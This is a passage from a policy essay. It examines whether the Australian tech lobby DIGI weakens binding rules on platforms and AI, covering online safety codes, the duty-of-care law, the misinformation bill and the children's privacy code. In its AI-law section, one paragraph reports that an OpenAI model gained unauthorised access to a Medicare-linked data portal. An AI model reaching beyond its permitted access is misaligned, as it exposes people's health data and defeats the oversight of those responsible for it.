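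This is a good argument for consulting companies closely, but a regulator can do that and still write the first draft. The 285 participants are evidence of technical input, but they came from the industry the codes regulate. DIGI thought in hindsight that more extensive consultation with industry and others would have helped both sides agree earlier on the measures the Commissioner considered essential.

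DIGI also criticised how the regulator makes decisions, and some of its criticisms resemble those made of DIGI. In the same 2024 submission, it objected that the Commissioner kept no public record of decisions classifying online material, which left companies unsure where the limits were. It asked for clear guidelines, a record of decisions, and an independent board to hear appeals from people affected. These safeguards are sensible for any body that judges others, and they would also benefit DIGI's own complaints system, especially at the stage where DIGI decides whether a complaint is eligible.

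The second round produced the codes on age-restricted material, which cover pornography, extreme violence, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They apply to AI chatbots as well as older services. DIGI had asked the government to postpone this round until after the statutory review of the Act, or at least to allow 12 months for drafting. The round went ahead, and the codes took effect in March 2026. They will probably not last long, which in hindsight gives DIGI's request some support. But waiting would have left children without these protections in the meantime.

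### The law that replaces the codes

The statutory review found that the existing system, including the codes, had "delivered important protections" but could no longer deal with the scale and complexity of online harm, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. The review recommended an overarching duty of care, which would require services to prevent foreseeable harm as well as respond to it. The government published its response on 14 April 2026 (Australian Government, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, 2026), and parliament passed the law on 25 November.

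Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) describes the law as replacing a patchwork of online codes. The law takes effect in a year, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. The government's exposure draft of 8 September proposed repealing the part of the Online Safety Act that provides for industry codes and standards 12 months after the law receives royal assent. On that timetable, the registered codes would stay enforceable until late 2027. Associations such as DIGI would then lose their formal role in drafting codes, and the Commissioner's standards for messaging, websites and apps would also end.

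Parliament now sets the main duty and the lists of harmful material. The draft would have let the communications minister add to those lists by regulation, but the government removed that power after a backlash, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). The list for children still ends with an open category of other material that may cause them serious harm. Companies must assess the risks of their own services, so they will keep considerable influence over what the duty means in practice. But the Commissioner can challenge their choices under a standard that industry did not write.

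DIGI also saw weaknesses in the codes. Its main recommendation in 2024 was to replace the overlapping codes, standards and expectations with one set of mandatory requirements, proportionate to each service's risk. It gave the example of a calculator app, which poses no safety risk however many people download it. The new law partly adopts this approach. Communications minister Anika Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

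But DIGI did not want a broad duty of care. It argued that this would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to show that a lack of care had caused a user objectively identifiable injury. It rejected the comparison with workplace safety law because an employer has a much closer relationship with its staff than a platform has with its users. It also pointed out that online harm often comes from what users do to each other.

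The point about proving injury is weaker against the preventive part of the law, because the Commissioner can act before anyone is hurt. It may matter more in private lawsuits. Legal academics whom So cites expect the law to let people sue platforms whose design or operation harms them, but a teenager's family would still have to show that the platform, and not something else in the teenager's life, caused the harm.

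Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap, all DIGI members, warned that the bill would lead to censorship. The eSafety Commissioner rejected this, according to *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026). The government's amendments partly addressed the concern by removing the minister's power and exempting material such as journalism, academic research and public health information from what platforms must suppress.

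The law will do much less about the misinformation code. UTS (2026) saw little in the September draft to suggest that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity, because the draft framed safety as protection from harmful content and conduct. Europe's Digital Services Act treats those risks as central. In 2024, DIGI asked for the Australian Act to concentrate on psychological and physical harm to users and leave harm to society to other laws.

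Even the draft's provisions for researchers would probably not have helped Reset.Tech Australia. The draft provided for schemes that would make platforms share data, and it protected researchers from civil lawsuits if they tested services with false identities. But both measures applied only to approved researchers who were employed by Australian universities and working on matters that the Act covers. An independent group that wanted to repeat the 2023 test of electoral misinformation would have trouble meeting either condition. If it found that a signatory was breaking its promises, it would still have to complain to DIGI.

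## Does DIGI work against binding rules on platforms and AI?

Australia has no binding law on misinformation, so DIGI still handles complaints about it. Industry lobbying is an obvious possible reason for the lack of a law. People who say that DIGI works against binding rules may mean that it lobbies for its members, that it opposes or narrows laws, or that it offers codes so that governments will not pass laws.

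DIGI says openly that it lobbies, but that statement does not show which laws it lobbies for or against.

In 2023, while the government was consulting on a misinformation bill, InnovationAus reported that "Big Tech" and the Coalition, then the main opposition in parliament, already opposed the proposed powers. "Big Tech" could mean DIGI, its members or other companies. Checking whether DIGI opposed the powers requires comparing what the government proposed with what DIGI asked for.

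Reset.Tech Australia comes closest to saying that codes are a substitute for law. In its 2024 briefing on the misinformation bill, it called the industry codes process "ineffective and hostile" and said it "lets Big Tech off easy". This criticism is about the effects of codes, and it could be right even if DIGI never intended to prevent legislation. To prove that a code replaced a law, a critic would need evidence that DIGI offered the code in place of the law and that the government did not legislate because of it.

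DIGI's submissions are good evidence that it narrows binding rules. Their evidence that it promotes self-regulation as a substitute for such rules is limited to misinformation, and they contain less outright opposition to them than "works against" suggests.

### What DIGI asked for

In 2019 DIGI argued against eight of the 23 recommendations from the competition regulator's Digital Platforms Inquiry. Its opposition was selective, though the count doesn't measure how much those eight mattered. DIGI was similarly selective in four later submissions.

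| Proposal | DIGI supported | DIGI wanted changes | DIGI opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer rules for platforms (February 2023) | An ombudsman-style complaints scheme; privacy law reform | Separate treatment of consumer and competition issues | A new framework on top of existing laws |
| Draft misinformation bill (August 2023) | ACMA oversight; duties to keep and provide records | Codes and standards for disinformation only | An open-ended power to get information from individuals |
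| Classification of films, games and publications (May 2024) | A single national regulator | Duties to classify online content only for its creators and publishers | Applying new duties to existing content |
| Children's privacy code (2026) | A binding code | Fewer consent requests; 12 to 24 months to phase it in | A "strictly necessary" test for using children's data |

The competition regulator's report that proposed the consumer rules also proposed new competition rules for digital platforms. In its February submission, DIGI (2023) took no position on the competition proposals because its members were "of varying sizes and market status". A rule that stopped a search engine from favouring its own shopping results could hurt Google and help eBay, both of which were DIGI members. The submission is therefore poor evidence that DIGI fights competition law, although its larger members could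 still do so separately.

DIGI questioned the regulator's view that existing laws did not adequately protect consumers. It said that Australia, as a small market, could "wait and see" how the major foreign laws worked. Waiting lets a country copy what succeeds and avoid conflicting requirements, but it leaves consumers without the new protection in the meantime. The argument is therefore much stronger for an uncertain harm than for one that is already widespread.

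DIGI's other main argument was that new rules would duplicate other reforms. The regulator was worried about excessive tracking and "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. DIGI replied that these were privacy problems, which the government was expected to address by reforming the Privacy Act. It supported a proposed requirement that companies use personal information in a "fair and reasonable" way. Three years later, DIGI noted in its submission on the children's privacy code that the government had only recently signalled that it intended to introduce that requirement.

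DIGI had supported the reform and was not responsible for all of that delay, but a law that does not yet exist cannot duplicate another one. In the 2026 submission, DIGI also asked the privacy regulator to weigh each new duty against existing protections and other reforms, including consumer law reforms on unfair trading. In 2023, it had referred the consumer regulator to privacy law. Each request makes sense by itself, since two regulators can easily impose conflicting duties for the same conduct. But together, the requests could leave a problem unaddressed because no regulator is willing to act first.

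Classification is a milder case. DIGI (2024) argued that whoever makes or publishes a film knows more about it than the service that carries it, and that online services already had duties under the Online Safety Act. Leaving classification to makers and publishers is sensible, but it would also move work away from many of DIGI's members.

### The children's privacy code

The children's code is direct regulation despite its name, because the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, drafted it. DIGI (2026) said it "strongly supports" having such a code. It mainly objected to the rule that, by default, services could use a child's data only where "strictly necessary". It wanted the "reasonably necessary" test from existing privacy law, or an approach modelled on Britain's code for children.

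The difference could be large. A video app could argue that a child's viewing history is reasonably necessary to recommend suitable videos, even though the app does not strictly need it to play the next one. DIGI said the stricter test might also block uses of data that protect children, such as signals that help detect harmful content. An explicit exception for safety would meet much of this concern without relaxing the test for other uses.

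DIGI makes a more concrete case on consent, using the example of a parent with children aged 12 and 14 who each use five kinds of service, such as gaming, music streaming and social media. The draft would require parental consent and the child's own agreement at sign-up, yearly renewal, and separate consent for each important use of data. DIGI counted at least 20 consent obligations for this family, falling at different times of the year. A parent who gets that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them. Services could avoid some of the requests by collecting less data, but DIGI has identified a weakness in relying on consent.

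It also warned that a service might check every user's age in order to apply the code only to children, and so collect more personal information, including from adults, under a code that aims to reduce collection. These objections are serious, and DIGI's critics could accept them without accepting the weaker test. Although DIGI supported the code "strongly", it still tried to narrow it by asking for a lower threshold, fewer consents and up to two years or more to comply.

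### The misinformation bill

In February 2023 DIGI supported the government's plan to give ACMA a formal, long-term role on misinformation. The government then published a draft bill under which ACMA could have required platforms to keep and hand over records, requested an industry code, and made a binding standard if a code failed. In "exceptional and urgent circumstances", ACMA could have made a standard without waiting for a code to fail. The government said ACMA would have no power over individual posts.

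By August, DIGI (2023) had 47 recommendations, many of which would have narrowed the bill. It still supported stronger oversight of its code and agreed that ACMA should be able to demand records about both misinformation and disinformation. But it asked that the powers over codes and standards "be limited to disinformation, not misinformation", and that ACMA use them only after finding systemic failures in an industry.

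Suppose fake accounts told voters the wrong polling day. Under DIGI's version, ACMA could have required a code if platforms were systematically failing to deal with such campaigns. If thousands of confused voters spread the same claim instead, ACMA could have asked for records but could not have set binding rules on what platforms should do about it.

DIGI also wanted the law to allow at least 12 to 24 months for writing a code, and the same again before ACMA could declare the code a failure. A standard could then have taken two to four years. The drafting time was realistic, since the first online safety codes took 20 months, but the second wait is harder to justify when a code is plainly failing. DIGI asked parliament to remove the urgent route to a standard, or at least to define it clearly and make urgent standards expire.

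Another request would have limited what the public could learn. The draft referred to records on the prevalence of false content, or how common it is on a platform. DIGI wanted to replace "prevalence" with "trends" because it thought measuring prevalence would require platforms to check the truth of everything users posted. Checking every post would be impossible, but a platform could estimate prevalence from a random sample. Without such estimates, the new records would have been as hard to interpret as the removal counts in the voluntary transparency reports.

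DIGI's argument about free speech was stronger. The draft bill covered harm to the integrity of government institutions, and DIGI objected that platforms might respond by shielding ministers and public bodies from criticism. It also wanted ACMA to consult the public before making a standard and to publish reasons and evidence for its decisions, which people with no commercial interest in the bill could also request.

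DIGI thought the 2023 draft bill gave ACMA too much discretion. Reset.Tech Australia supported stronger powers, but thought the 2024 bill left companies too much control because it still relied first on industry codes, with a standard from ACMA as a "last resort". It wanted an early standard on public transparency, access to platform data, and legal protection for accredited researchers.

The government abandoned the bill in November 2024. Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, said it could not pass the Senate. Free-speech objections had been central to the opposition in parliament, so the lack of Senate votes is the best-supported explanation for the government's decision.

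Lobbying may have contributed to the bill's collapse. DIGI and the bill's opponents in parliament both argued that it threatened political speech, and an industry's legal objections can help politicians who already want to oppose a bill. But the Coalition had its own political reasons for resisting government involvement in disputes about truth, and there is no known evidence that DIGI changed the result, such as senators who changed their position after hearing from it. DIGI had also asked for a narrower law rather than none, and the collapse removed the record-keeping powers it had supported along with those it disliked. Its members nevertheless avoided binding duties on misinformation.

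### Did DIGI offer codes in place of law?

The government asked for a voluntary misinformation code before there was any bill to block, so the code's origin is weak evidence that DIGI uses voluntary codes as a substitute for binding rules. In 2023, DIGI asked whether parliament intended signatories to have the existing code registered, which would have made it enforceable, or to replace it. It did not tell parliament that the code made legislation unnecessary.

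DIGI's open request to limit ACMA's powers is better evidence. For ordinary misinformation, which is one part of the problem, the limits would have left the voluntary code as the main set of commitments, in place of binding rules. ACMA could have collected information but not required anything stronger.

In its 2025 review, DIGI also raised the possibility of removing misinformation from the voluntary code, which makes this look worse. If parliament had accepted DIGI's limit in 2023 and DIGI had then narrowed the code, neither the law nor the code would have required platforms to act on the confused voters' posts. DIGI can fairly reply that it only asked about the change. But its concern that judging content is subjective supports having fewer rules on misinformation, not the claim that a flexible code can replace a law.

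The claim that DIGI offers voluntary schemes in place of binding rules fits other subjects less well. DIGI supported a children's privacy code that the regulator wrote, and in 2024 it asked for a single set of mandatory online safety requirements. On these subjects it tried to influence what binding rules would say and did not offer a voluntary scheme.

### AI law

Australia has changed its approach to regulating AI several times. In 2023 the government consulted on how to make AI safe and responsible, and in 2024 it proposed mandatory guardrails, which would place legal duties on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* reported that these would require testing before and after release, labelling of AI systems, and clear accountability. A voluntary standard was to apply while the government decided how to legislate.

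The government's later National AI Plan relied on existing laws. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, backed this approach in *Harnessing data and digital technology* and said governments should introduce technology-specific rules "only as a last resort". This conclusion resembles DIGI's 2023 case for using existing laws and regulators, and DIGI had made a submission to the commission's inquiry in June 2025. The resemblance does not show that DIGI influenced the commission, because the commission had its own reasons to worry that bad regulation would slow the adoption of AI.

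Critics objected to the lack of new rules. Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) had already recommended avoiding both voluntary and co-regulatory models for AI, so even a code that a regulator could enforce would not have satisfied the group. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* (March 2026), Bello y Villarino and Fraser questioned whether the plan did enough. They cited a warning from the AI researcher Toby Walsh that young people risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". Walsh's warning concerned the technology industry broadly, and no named critic appears to have tied DIGI to a particular decision on AI.

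In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A later review recommended that the government consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. This suggests that existing law did not clearly require such reports, which is a weakness in relying on it. On 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, and would face significant penalties for breaches. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also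 have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

These duties are narrower in one respect than the 2024 guardrails, which would also have covered organisations that deploy high-risk AI made by someone else. They are still direct regulation, so whatever influence industry had did not keep the government committed to relying on existing laws alone.

DIGI's role here is hard to establish. No DIGI submission on the 2023 consultation or the 2024 guardrails has been found, nor any DIGI comment on the proposed regulator or the Office of AI, though these may exist. The government set up the office in July 2026 to coordinate policy, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). *Australia's tech leaders back Albanese's AI strategy* (Tarre, 2026) quotes industry figures on the new office, but none from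 DIGI. Several of them wanted clearer national rules because uncertainty was holding businesses back.

DIGI's membership may be one reason for its low profile. OpenAI is not on its June 2026 member list, and DIGI says it works only on issues that all its founding members share. Google, Meta and Microsoft have an obvious interest in rules for advanced models, but HelloFresh has much less.

Not all of DIGI's usual arguments lead to weaker rules when applied to AI. InnovationAus described the 2024 guardrails as consistent with the approach in Canada and the EU, so a call for international consistency could have supported them. The argument that new rules duplicate existing law is stronger against a general AI law than against a duty to report incidents, if no existing law contains that duty.

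DIGI's clearest known position on a binding rule for AI services is in its submission on the children's privacy code. DIGI pointed out that the code would cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots, if children were likely to use them. It listed them among many very different services that it said should not all face the same strict requirements. Under DIGI's preferred test, a chatbot company could more easily argue that it was "reasonably necessary" to keep a child's past conversations to tailor later answers.
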